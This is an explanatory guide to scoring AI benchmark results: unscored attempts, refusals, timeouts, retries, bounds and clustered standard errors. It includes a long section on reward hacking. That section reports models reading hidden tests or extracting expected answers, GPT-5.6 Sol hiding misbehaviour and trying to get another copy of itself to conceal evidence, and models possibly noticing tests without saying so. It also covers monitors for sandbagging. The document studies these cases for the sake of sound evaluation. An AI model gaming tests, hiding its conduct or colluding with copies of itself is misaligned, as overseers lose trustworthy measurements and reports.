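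Sometimes experts can't settle whether a question is sound. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. It verified 668 as written and 1,143 after revision, and put the other 689 in a separate set with their problems documented. The separate set keeps doubtful questions out of the main score and lets other experts resolve them later.

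(When a question is clear but competent raters disagree about the quality of an answer, evaluators can collect response sets instead of choosing one reading.)

### Hedged, multiple, incomplete and malformed answers

A model can give an unclear answer to a clear question. If the correct number of invoices is 60, a reply of "probably 60" should pass, because the model commits to one value and is honest about its doubt. A reply of "60 or 61" should fail, because it leaves the decision to the user. When a model first writes 61 and then corrects itself, the fairest rule is to score the last answer, and the instructions should state this rule.

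If part of an answer is missing, the evaluator can score that part as a failure and apply the usual rule on partial credit. But the model may have stopped because it reached a limit on the length of its output. Terminal-Bench reports that most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 were refusals and outputs that exceeded this limit. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded it, and used 21.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. These failures are valid results for the settings the maintainers used, but Sonnet 5 might have done better if they had switched on a setting that allows longer outputs.

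How to score a badly formatted answer depends on who will use the output. If another program has to read it, a malformed answer is useless and should fail. If the format only makes scoring easier, the evaluator learns more by looking for the answer in the text. In the example with 100 attempts, if four of the six malformed answers are correct, the score rises from 52 out of 92 (56.5%) to 56 out of 92 (60.9%).

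Inspect can do this with fewer calls to a model grader. As UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* explains, the evaluator can run an exact comparison first and send only the answers that don't match to the grader. The software records which scorer produced each verdict. The exact comparison must almost never pass a wrong answer, because the grader doesn't check answers that match.

An evaluator could also ask the model to repeat its answer in the right format. The model may change its answer when it does this, so the evaluator has to offer the second try to every model under the same conditions and reject any new content.

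How to score a refusal also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that wants work done gets nothing from a refusal, so it should count refusals as failures. In a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a refusal reveals little about what the model can do, so counting it as a failure could make the model look less capable than it is.

By default, Inspect scores whatever the model produced before or during a refusal. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes an option that treats refusals as errors, which takes them out of the average. In the example, this option would raise the score from 56.5% to 59.1% (52 out of 88). A benchmark's maintainers can also remove tasks that models refuse, as Terminal-Bench's did with two. That makes the score a better measure of ability, but buyers can't tell from it that some models won't do this kind of work.

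### How Inspect decides what counts

UK AISI's scoring policy for Inspect distinguishes three outcomes: a verdict on the model, an error, and an unscored result. Normally, only verdicts count in the average. An error means something broke, such as the connection, the container or the scorer's code. An unscored result means the scorer ran to the end but couldn't reach a verdict.

Under the policy, whether an attempt gets a verdict or is left unscored depends on whose output was at fault. A badly formatted answer counts against the model, but an unreadable verdict from a model grader leaves the attempt unscored, because the grader is part of the measuring instrument. UK AISI also provides standard labels for recording the reason.

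| Label in Inspect | What happened | Whose failure |
|---|---|---|
| invalid_response_format | The answer was unreadable or in the wrong format | Model under test |
| refusal | The scorer detected a refusal | Model under test |
| no_response | The answer was empty | Model under test |
| grader_failed | The grader gave no usable verdict | Grader |
| scoring_failed | The scorer gave no result for another reason | Scorer |

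Inspect also handles errors and unscored results differently. By default, it stops the whole evaluation at the first error, but the evaluator can set it to continue, to tolerate a certain number or share of errors, or to retry. A retry can repeat the entire attempt, including the model's work. An unscored result doesn't trigger a retry, so the evaluator has to arrange to have the stored answer graded again.

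When the grader fails, grading the stored answer again is better than making a new attempt, which would give the model a second chance. For example, *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional projects, keeps an agent's submission if grading fails and doesn't have the agent produce another one.

An evaluator can also use several graders, but must then decide how to treat a missing vote. UK AISI requires more than half of all the graders to agree. If two of three graders pass an answer and the third returns nonsense, the answer passes. If one passes it, one fails it and one returns nonsense, the answer is unscored. Inspect's older rule chose the most common verdict and broke ties by the order in which the evaluator had listed the graders.

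With Inspect's default treatment of malformed answers and refusals, the 100 attempts score 56.5%, if the evaluator has set it to continue after errors. The summary shows 92 scored results and 3 unscored ones. The 5 infrastructure failures appear only as errors on the individual attempts, so readers who check only the unscored count will miss them.

Averaging repeated attempts can hide even more missing verdicts. Suppose a model tries the invoice task four times. One attempt passes, and the grader returns an unreadable verdict on the other three. By default, Inspect averages only the attempts with a verdict, so the task gets a perfect 1.0. Because the task has a score, the summary reports no unscored results for it. If the three missing verdicts had been fails, the score would have been 0.25.

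The task also has the same weight in the benchmark's average as a task with four verdicts. The individual records still show what happened, so the evaluator should count unscored attempts and the reasons for them there, before any averaging. Inspect can lose the reasons when they differ between attempts, and its default average turns both "no answer" and "wrong answer" into zero.

### Memory limits and timeouts

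UK AISI's question of whose output failed is harder to answer when a container runs out of memory. The limit may have been too tight, or the model may have chosen a wasteful approach. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows that both happen. Under the strictest of six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, and 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

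This is a strong reason not to drop such attempts without checking them. Suppose a model passes 50% of all its attempts, and the 5.8% that crash would all have failed. Dropping the crashed attempts would raise the score to about 53%.

When Anthropic removed the limits altogether, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Agents could now use methods that needed more memory than the limits had allowed. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing several large software packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before these models write any code. Other models do the mathematics with Python's standard tools, which need far less memory.

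Running out of memory is the model's failure if efficiency is meant to be part of the test, but the evaluator's if a sound solution barely fits within the limit. When repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the two with a practical rule, raising tight limits so that the reference solution had at least 1.5 times the resources it needed. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the container, so that a brief peak doesn't end the attempt.

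Time limits raise the same problem on a larger scale. Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts accounted for more than half of the failed attempts on the repaired version, and for about 68% with some harnesses. Much of the apparent difference in ability between harnesses was due to speed. Under the standard limit, two harnesses running GPT-5.4 were 20 percentage points apart, but the gap closed with more time. For GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points.

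Counting a timeout as a failure can be reasonable, because speed can matter to users and an agent that repeats the same steps for hours without progress has failed. But a timeout can also occur because the provider's computers were slow. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic, although it didn't measure the effect. An evaluator who counts timeouts as failures should publish the time limit and measure how long each attempt spent waiting for the provider.

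Terminal-Bench 4.0 largely avoids the problem by giving every task eight hours, and the leading models now rarely or never run out of time. The longer limit uses more computing time and makes the benchmark less suitable for comparing speed.

After a timeout, the evaluator can still score what the agent has left behind. An agent that had repaired the invoice program and was only rechecking it would then pass. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computer infrastructure, follows this rule. If the set-up fails before the agent starts, the benchmark makes a new attempt and doesn't score the old one. Once the agent has started, the scorer runs even after a timeout or crash. If checks fail because the agent cut off a network connection, those failures count. If the damage is so severe that the scorer can't run, the attempt gets zero, so that an agent can't earn another try by breaking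 its own environment. The results list these attempts separately.

Other evaluators use slightly different rules. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make programs run faster, counts timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes infrastructure failures but counts a timeout as a failure if the scorer returned a result. Such rules only work if the harness records why each attempt ended. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends storing this reason with the attempt's length and the prompt version.

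### How missing attempts bias the score

Dropping failed measurements does little harm if they occur at random, but they usually don't, because longer attempts give more time for something to break. If each hour of work carries a 2% risk of a lost connection, a one-hour attempt has a 98% chance of finishing and a ten-hour attempt only about 82%.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 short tasks, of which a model passes 40, and 50 long tasks, of which it passes 10. Its true score is 50%. Then 20 of the long attempts are interrupted for reasons unrelated to how well the model was doing, and it passes 6 of the remaining 30. Without the interrupted attempts, the score is 46 out of 80, or 57.5%, because the average includes fewer difficult tasks.

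In this example, the evaluator can correct the bias by calculating separate success rates for short tasks (80%) and long tasks (20%) and giving both groups their original weight, which brings the result back to 50%. The correction fails if attempts that were going badly were also more likely to break off, as in Anthropic's test with tight memory limits.

A slow model takes longer on each attempt, so it may be left without a verdict on more of the difficult tasks than a fast one. If the evaluator drops those attempts, the slow model gains an advantage. Missing results also affect the standard error, the usual measure of how much a score might vary by chance. UK AISI warns that two evaluations with the same scorer can have different standard errors just because one has more missing values.

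Retrying gives every task a verdict, but it can bias the results. Suppose a model passes a task 40% of the time, gives a wrong answer 20% of the time, and crashes the container the other 40% by starting a program that needs too much memory. If the evaluator retries every crash until the attempt finishes, the pass rate becomes 40 out of 60, or 67%, because each crash gives the model another chance to pass. UK AISI therefore advises comparing the results of retried attempts with those of attempts that weren't retried.

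Retries are also risky when an action has consequences. If the connection breaks just after an agent has sent a payment, repeating the action may send the money twice. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents with tools fail, retried temporary connection errors only a limited number of times and never automatically repeated an action with consequences. It also didn't treat an unscored attempt as a refusal or as a correct decision to do nothing. Otherwise, a broken agent would pass tasks where the right response is not to act.

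Counting every failed measurement as a failure prevents these biases from raising a score, but it makes the score too low. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) uses this approach. On five Terminal-Bench 1.1 tasks, the tests ran out of time for both systems being compared. The tests still didn't finish when they were rerun on one set of answers with a one-hour limit. These five failures lowered both scores, although they were not evidence about either system. They didn't distort the difference between the scores, because the same five tasks were affected for both systems.

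### Best-case and worst-case scores

When nobody can tell what the missing verdicts would have been, the evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest scores they allow.

- Worst case = passes / planned attempts
- Best case = (passes + unscored attempts) / planned attempts

In the example with 100 attempts, malformed answers and refusals count as failures, which leaves 8 failed measurements. The score is 52% if all 8 would have failed and 60% if all 8 would have passed. The 56.5% figure holds only if the 8 would have passed at the same rate as the other 92.

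The range is especially useful when the evaluator compares models. Suppose a second model completes all 100 attempts and passes 58. The first model seems to be ahead if only clear answers count, with 63.4%, but falls behind, with 56.5%, if malformed answers and refusals count as failures. Its range extends to 60%, so it could still be ahead once the missing verdicts are known, and the evaluator can't say which model did better on these tasks.

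The evaluator can often narrow the range with little work. The three attempts with unreadable verdicts have complete answers, so a person could grade them in a few minutes. If two of them pass, the range shrinks to between 54% and 59%. The five infrastructure failures need new attempts, which are also worth running if the agent didn't cause the failures.

The range covers only the missing verdicts. Chance adds uncertainty of roughly 10 percentage points in either direction with about 100 attempts. When very few verdicts are missing, the range is so narrow that the choice of rule hardly matters. In the additional experiments of *From Evidence to Action*, for example, 2,062 of 2,073 planned attempts had a score, so the best and worst cases were about half a percentage point apart.

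### What to fix in advance and what to publish

Evaluators should write down their rules before they see any results, because each rule can favour a particular model. For an evaluation of finished work, such as the invoice task, these rules would be reasonable.

| What happened | Rule |
|---|---|
| The question turns out to have two defensible answers | Accept both and score all models again. If the question needs new wording, all models make new attempts. |
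| The answer offers alternatives or ignores the stated format | Fail |
| The model refuses | Fail, with a separate count of refusals |
| The set-up fails before the model starts | New attempt, at most three times |
| The provider or a machine fails while the model is working, and the model didn't cause it | New attempt, at most three times, then unscored |
| The model reaches the published time or memory limit | Score what it has left behind |
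| The grader's verdict is unreadable | Grade the same answer again, then ask a person |

(Attempts that broke the rules need a rule of their own, since the scorer usually reaches a verdict on them.)

The evaluator also has to set the time and memory limits in advance, choose how to average repeated attempts, and decide how many missing verdicts would make the result unfit to publish. If 30% of the verdicts are missing, for example, the best and worst possible scores are 30 percentage points apart, and finding the technical fault is more useful than reporting a score.

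The published results should start with the number of planned attempts. *From Evidence to Action* uses "coverage" for the share of planned attempts that received a score, which is 92% in the example. Readers also need the number of passes and retries, and the number of fails and unscored attempts for each reason. The evaluator should list these figures separately for each model, because high total coverage can hide one model with many missing results.

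*Accelerate Bench* is a good example of how to report retries and discarded runs. For eight agents that each attempted 32 tasks three times, it lists 768 scored runs and 414 unscored ones.

| Why a run has no score | Runs |
|---|---|
| The connection to the model failed even after retries | 215 |
| The infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
| The run was valid, but three more recent ones were available | 65 |
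| The infrastructure caused an error during the run | 18 |
| The run ended in an error of unknown origin | 4 |
| The scorer failed or its result was missing | 4 |

The 65 surplus runs would have allowed the developers to choose each agent's best results. To rule this out, they state that they selected runs only by completion time and status, never by score. An evaluator with simpler results can give the essential counts in a few lines under the headline figure:

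> The score is 56.5% (52 of 92 scored attempts). The failed attempts were 30 wrong answers, 6 malformed answers and 4 refusals. Of the 100 planned attempts, 8 were not scored, 5 because of infrastructure failures and 3 because of grader failures. No attempts were retried. If all 100 attempts had received verdicts, the score would have been between 52% and 60%.

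## Attempts that pass by breaking the rules

In some attempts, the model gets a clear pass from the scorer by breaking the rules. Suppose a model explains the invoice bug correctly but, instead of fixing it, obtains the correct totals for the 500 hidden test invoices and makes its function return them. All four checks succeed, but the shop's next invoice may still be one cent off.

METR (2026), in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. METR also uses the common term "reward hacking" for this behaviour.

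### What counts as cheating

Three other things can look like cheating in a transcript. The invoice task shows the differences.

| What the model does | What it is | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| It finds a correct rounding function elsewhere in the shop's program and uses it | Legitimate shortcut | Passes the attempt |
| It corrects a stored invoice because it thinks the ban covers only invoices that customers have paid | Honest misreading | Fails the attempt and checks whether the wording is clear |
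| Its repair is wrong for refunds, which it never considered, and the hidden tests contain no refunds | Flaw in the task | Adds refunds to the tests and scores all stored attempts again |
| It obtains the hidden totals and returns them | Cheating | Applies the rule for cheating |

A shortcut can save almost all of the work and still be legitimate, because users rarely care how hard a solution was to find. But a legitimate shortcut can be hard to distinguish from cheating. On the KernelBench tasks whose correct answer is always 1/n, a model could return 1/n because it noticed that the algebra simplifies to that, which is good programming, or because it noticed that 1/n would pass the tests. The code would be the same in both cases, and only the transcript might show the model's reason.

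Unwritten rules cause the most disputes. For example, Claude used the version history left over from earlier attempts, but reading a project's history is normal for a programmer. The evaluator should treat such a case as a flaw in the task unless the instructions ruled the action out or any sensible reader would have known it wasn't allowed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, a standard that could help in such cases.

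An evaluator can overturn a pass without proving that the model intended to cheat. A function that returns copied totals isn't a repair, whatever led the model to write it. Intent matters more if the evaluator also publishes a cheating rate, because readers will take that rate as a description of how the model behaves.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. METR detected cheating more often than for any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness, but didn't publish the rate. In one task, the model obtained information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

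METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not published |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Each interval is also calculated as if its treatment were the right one, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which treatment to use.

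The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, when METR corrected an error in its statistical model in March 2026, its time horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. METR (2026) warned at the time that its results were becoming more sensitive to such choices because models were approaching the limit of what its tasks could measure.

The time horizon is so sensitive because it is the task length at which predicted success falls to one half, and for a strong model, only the longest tasks can locate that point. The Decoder reports that 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose a model attempts each of these five tasks six times, and of the 30 attempts it passes 9 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 15. Its success rate on these tasks is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator drops the cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating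 counts as success. The first rate puts the time horizon below the length of these tasks. The other two put it above, where there are hardly any tasks to check it against.

The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. When METR (2026) introduced this set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. On its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are far above that limit. The standard estimate of 11.3 hours is below it, but its interval extends above 16 hours.

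METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication because METR had received confidential information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to the review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

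GPT-5.4, which METR added to its published estimates in April 2026, was a milder case. The news site gentic.news reports that METR put the model's time horizon at about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. These figures are secondhand, and the site wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own, so they need some caution.

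The same site gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.4 is far behind under METR's standard rule but would seem slightly ahead if its cheating counted as success. The second comparison would be fair only if the evaluator also counted any cheating by Opus 4.6 as success.

### Failure, success or neither

Each treatment assumes something about what would have happened if the model hadn't cheated. In the example with 30 attempts, counting the 15 cheating attempts as failures assumes none would have succeeded honestly. Counting them as successes assumes all would have. Dropping them assumes they would have succeeded at the same 60% rate as the other attempts.

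**Counting cheating as failure** gives buyers the most useful score, because it estimates how often the model delivers a permitted solution under the conditions of the test. A shop that asks for a repair can't use a list of copied totals. This rule also gives developers no reason to train models that cheat, as long as the evaluator catches the cheating.

However, this treatment can hide ability. A model that could have repaired the program in an hour fails if it copies the totals instead. This is a serious drawback when testing whether a model is dangerous, because the model might do the real work where it can't cheat. The score also depends on how many weaknesses the environment has. A model that tends to cheat will score lower on a badly protected benchmark than on a well-protected one of the same difficulty.

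**Counting cheating as success** measures the score the model obtained, which may have little to do with the skill the benchmark tests. Getting at a hidden answer takes skill, but it doesn't show whether a model can train an image classifier. This treatment is most useful as an upper limit in a risk assessment. If a model stays below a worrying level even when all its cheating counts as success, the evaluator doesn't need to determine what it could have done without cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the limit was too high to rule anything out.

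If a supposed violation turns out to be a strategy that the instructions allowed, the evaluator should reclassify the attempt as legitimate, along with all other models' attempts that used the same strategy.

**Dropping the attempts** avoids judging work that the model never did. METR did this in its 2025 comparison of tests and human review. Dropping them works well if a model cheats rarely, and as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. But if it cheats mainly on long tasks, this removes the most useful evidence. That happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had no data left for several informative long tasks.

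The best way to score cheating depends partly on when the model cheats. Suppose a model always tries to solve the task honestly first and cheats only after it has run out of ideas. In 10 attempts, it solves the task in 4 and cheats in the other 6. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives its honest success rate of 40%, while dropping them gives 100%.

Now suppose another model with the same ability looks for hidden answers at the start of 5 attempts and works honestly on the other 5, passing 2 of them. Counting cheating as failure gives 20%, and dropping the cheating attempts gives the correct 40%. Reviewers should therefore record whether the model had made a real effort before it cheated. If the harness saves intermediate versions of the work, they can also score the last version from before the violation, although the model might have improved it further.

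Models tested on the same benchmark can also differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the models cheated as often on an ordinary benchmark, neither counting cheating as failure nor dropping those attempts would compare their abilities fairly. The first rule would limit Gemini 3.8 Flash to a score of 37.2%, however capable it was, and the second would discard 62.8% of its attempts but only 0.8% of Astra's.

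### Repairing the task and trying again

The best way to find out what a model can do without cheating is to fix the weakness in the task and run the model again. Evaluators then have a measurement and don't need to assume how the cheating attempts would otherwise have turned out. This option also takes the most work, because someone has to find out how the model cheated, repair the task without changing its difficulty, and confirm that the reference solution still passes.

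New attempts also take time. METR runs about 1,000 attempts in an evaluation. In theory, this takes only about a day, but with repairs, restarts and review, it typically takes at least one to two weeks. The model may find another weakness in the new attempts, so the evaluator has to check those for cheating too.

Once the task is repaired, the evaluator has to repeat all of the model's attempts at it, including those in which the model didn't cheat. Repeating only the attempts with cheating would save money but inflate the score because, as with retries after a crash, the model would get a second chance only when the first try had gone badly. A model that succeeds honestly in 4 of 10 attempts and cheats in the other 6 would pass about 40% of the repeats, which would raise its score from 40% to 64%. Other models' old attempts can stand if the repair only closed a gap and somebody has checked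 the transcripts to confirm that those models never used it.

Not every violation justifies repairing the task. An evaluator can first calculate the score twice, counting cheating as failure and then as success. If the results are 61% and 62%, the choice hardly matters, and the evaluator can publish the lower figure and mention the other. If they are as far apart as they were for GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator should repair the tasks or withhold the headline figure. METR's general policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in.

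In June 2026, METR said it normally counts attempts that pass by breaking the rules as failures. Anyone who compares these figures with newer ones should check which rule Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) applied in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

### How METR finds cheating attempts

Evaluators can apply these rules only after finding the attempts that broke the rules of the task. METR starts looking once all attempts have finished. Language models and a keyword search flag suspicious transcripts, and METR's staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged attempts and decide which verdicts to change before METR calculates the time horizon. In the same round of checks, METR looks at whether the model had a large enough token budget, since a model that ran out may have failed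 for that reason alone.

The two automatic methods can complement each other. A keyword search is consistent but finds only the tricks its author anticipated. A language model can recognise unfamiliar tricks, though it may also flag harmless work, such as an agent reading the visible tests to understand a bug. METR (2026) reported in February that it had improved its automated monitors, which look for cheating and for models that deliberately perform below their ability.

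Review errors affect models differently. Suppose two models each make 100 attempts and honestly pass 50. The first also passes 20 by cheating, while the second never cheats. The reviewers catch 80% of the cheating and wrongly overturn 4% of the honest passes.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest passes that stand | 48 | 48 |
| Cheating attempts that still count as passes | 4 | 0 |
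| Score | 52% | 48% |
| Correct score if cheating counts as failure | 50% | 50% |

The model that cheats scores 4 points higher, although the two are equally good. Missed cheating raises its score, and wrongly overturned passes lower both scores. The overturned passes also make the honest model look worse than it is, because a reader who sees two of them will assume that it cheated twice. When a model rarely cheats, a large share of its flags may be false alarms, so human reviewers should confirm each flag before changing the verdict.

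If the evaluator counted cheating as success, errors in detecting it would not affect the score. If the evaluator dropped cheating attempts, wrongly flagging an honest pass would remove it from both the number of passes and the total number of attempts, and a pass achieved by undetected cheating would still count.

Scoring mistakes on the longest tasks distort a time horizon most. One wrong verdict changes the success rate over 1,000 attempts by 0.1 percentage points, but it changes the rate over the 30 attempts at the longest tasks by more than 3. A team with little time for review should read every passing attempt at the longest tasks, including those that no automatic check has flagged.

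METR's description of its process doesn't include an estimate of how much cheating the flags miss. An evaluator can estimate this by having people read a random sample of the unflagged passes. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if reviewers read 100 and find no cheating, the true share of unflagged passes that involved cheating could still be as high as about 3%.

Reviewers can also miss cheating because the model hides it. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes while working out what to do. OpenAI had avoided training the model on how this text looked to monitors. Such training could have taught the model to leave its intentions out of the text.

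METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, since this suggests that more dangerous tendencies would also have come to light. But METR could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating therefore isn't enough to show whether a model rarely cheats or hides it well. Transformer mentions a similar problem with another measure. Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, found that the model wrote about being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have noticed the tests less often, or it may have noticed them without mentioning it.

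### How instructions affect the cheating rate

METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. It didn't measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's account of the model makes it plausible. Transformer reports that OpenAI attributed the model's unwanted actions partly to overeagerness to finish the task and partly to reading instructions too permissively. Such a model may treat anything the instructions don't forbid as allowed.

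How often a model cheats depends on the situation as well as the wording. OpenAI also had the model respond to tasks that its employees had given to an earlier model. In about one in 400 coding tasks, the new model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. This figure includes other kinds of misbehaviour, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so it isn't comparable with a cheating rate on METR's tasks. But it is a reason not to assume that a model will cheat as often in ordinary work as it does in a test.

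Clear instructions make the verdict easier to defend, whatever they do to the rate. For the invoice task, the author could add this paragraph:

> Repair the calculation itself. Use only the files in the shop's folder and the standard documentation. Do not look for the tests we will use to check your work, or for their expected results. If you can't find a repair within these rules, say so in cause.txt.

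The last sentence gives the model a permitted way to end an attempt that isn't going well. The evaluator still has to protect the hidden tests, because the model may ignore instructions. An overly detailed list of forbidden methods may also point the model to a weakness it would otherwise have missed.

To measure how much the wording matters, an evaluator can run the same tasks with and without this paragraph. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 attempts without it and in 5 of 100 with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, though with so few attempts the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 24 points. Most of the cheating would then seem to come from a permissive reading of the task. If the rate hardly changed, the model would be breaking explicit rules, which is more worrying for anyone who plans to let it work unsupervised.

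The new wording can also change the score. If the model honestly solves 6 of the 15 tasks on which it no longer cheats, its score rises by 6 points under the rule that counts cheating as failure, although its ability is the same. All models in a comparison should therefore get the same wording, and the evaluator should publish it together with the number of cheating attempts for each model. With those figures, an entry for an evaluation of 100 attempts could read:

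> The score is 50% (50 of 100 attempts). Another 20 of the 100 attempts passed, but we counted them as failures because the model used hidden test results, which the instructions forbade. The score would be 70% if we counted these attempts as successes and 62.5% (50 of 80) if we excluded them. Two reviewers confirmed each case. In 14 of the 20, the model had first tried to solve the task by permitted means.

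## Combining verdicts into a headline figure

Two evaluators who agree on the verdict for every attempt can still publish different headline figures, because there are several reasonable ways to combine the verdicts.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of its attempts at the invoice task, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. If the evaluator runs three attempts (k = 3), the usual measures give these expected results.

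| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.7 | 70% | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
| Success in at least one of k attempts (pass@k) | 1 − 0.3³ | 97.3% | Can the model solve the task if somebody can pick out a good attempt? |
| Success in all k attempts (pass^k) | 0.7³ | 34.3% | Can a user count on the model every time? |

Success in at least one attempt is a useful measure when answers are easy to check. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can let a model try many times and keep the proof that works. But a shop owner who receives three repairs and can't tell which one is right gains little from the 97.3% chance that at least one of them is. Success in all attempts matters more for an agent that handles the same request for thousands of customers.

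Both measures depend heavily on k. With five attempts instead of three, the same model scores 99.8% and 16.8%, so neither figure can be interpreted without its k.

The average success rate over a whole benchmark doesn't determine how often a model succeeds at least once in three attempts, or in all three. Suppose one model succeeds in 70% of its attempts at every task, while another always solves 70 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 30. Both have a mean of 70%, but the first model scores 97.3% for at least one success in three and 34.3% for three successes, while the second scores 70% on both. The evaluator therefore has to calculate each measure task by task and then average the results.

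If there are more than k attempts per task, the evaluator can use them all. Suppose a model passes 6 of 8 attempts, and the evaluator wants to estimate its chance of three successes in a row. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight attempts, and in 20 of them all three passed, so the estimate is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the observed rate of 75% would give 42%, but this method overestimates on average. For a model with a true success rate of 70%, it gives an average estimate of 39.7% from eight attempts, when the correct figure is 34.3%.

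Scorer errors affect the chance of at least one pass in several attempts, and the chance of passing every attempt, more than they affect the mean. If a scorer wrongly passes 10% of bad attempts, independently each time, a model that never succeeds has a mean score of 10% but a 27% chance of at least one pass in three attempts. If the scorer wrongly fails 10% of good attempts, a perfect model passes all three attempts only 73% of the time.

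### Standard errors and task families

A success rate of 60% on 100 tasks is an estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks. The standard error is how much this estimate would typically vary from one set of such tasks to another. For 100 unrelated tasks with one attempt each, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The true rate is plausibly within about two standard errors, between 50% and 70%.

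Benchmark authors often write several versions of a task, however, and a model that can solve one version can often solve the others. Suppose the 100 tasks form 20 families of five, and the model passes all the tasks in 12 families and none in the other 8. The evaluator really has only 20 independent results. A clustered standard error takes this into account:

- Standard error = (1 / N) × √(sum of D² over all families)

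N is the number of tasks. To find D for a family, the evaluator subtracts the benchmark's average from the score on each of its tasks and adds up the differences. If the model passes all five tasks in a family, D = 5 × (1 − 0.6) = 2, and if it fails all five, D = 5 × (0 − 0.6) = −3. With 12 families passed and 8 failed, the squares of D add up to 12 × 4 + 8 × 9 = 120, so the standard error is √120 / 100, or 11 percentage points. The plausible range is now about 38% to 82%. If the tasks in a family were unrelated, positive and negative differences would partly cancel within each D, and the formula would give about 4.9 points again. The formula tends to underestimate the standard error when there are only a handful of families.

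Extra attempts don't solve this problem. Eight attempts at each of 100 tasks produce 800 verdicts, and treating them as independent would shrink the standard error to 1.7 points. But more attempts reduce only the error from variation between runs of the same task, not the error from testing only 100 tasks.

When two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should calculate the standard error from the difference between their results on each task, because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Suppose one model passes 60 of 100 unrelated tasks and another passes 55. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 7 points. If the models disagree on only 15 tasks, the task-by-task calculation gives a standard error of about 3.8 points. The difference could still be due to chance, but the comparison is almost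 twice as precise.

A standard error does not account for mistakes that would recur with new tasks. In the earlier example of a scorer that passes 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones, a model with a true success rate of 80% scores 74%. With 10,000 tasks, the range around that score would extend less than one percentage point either way and exclude the true rate. The standard error also leaves out the effects of the choice of harness, the treatment of missing verdicts and the possibility that the model saw the tasks in training.

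### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon combines the same kind of verdicts in a more elaborate way. METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores are a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. In March 2026, METR explained how it calculated the figure from about 230 tasks in about 80 families. Each model usually made eight attempts at each task, and every attempt either passed or failed.

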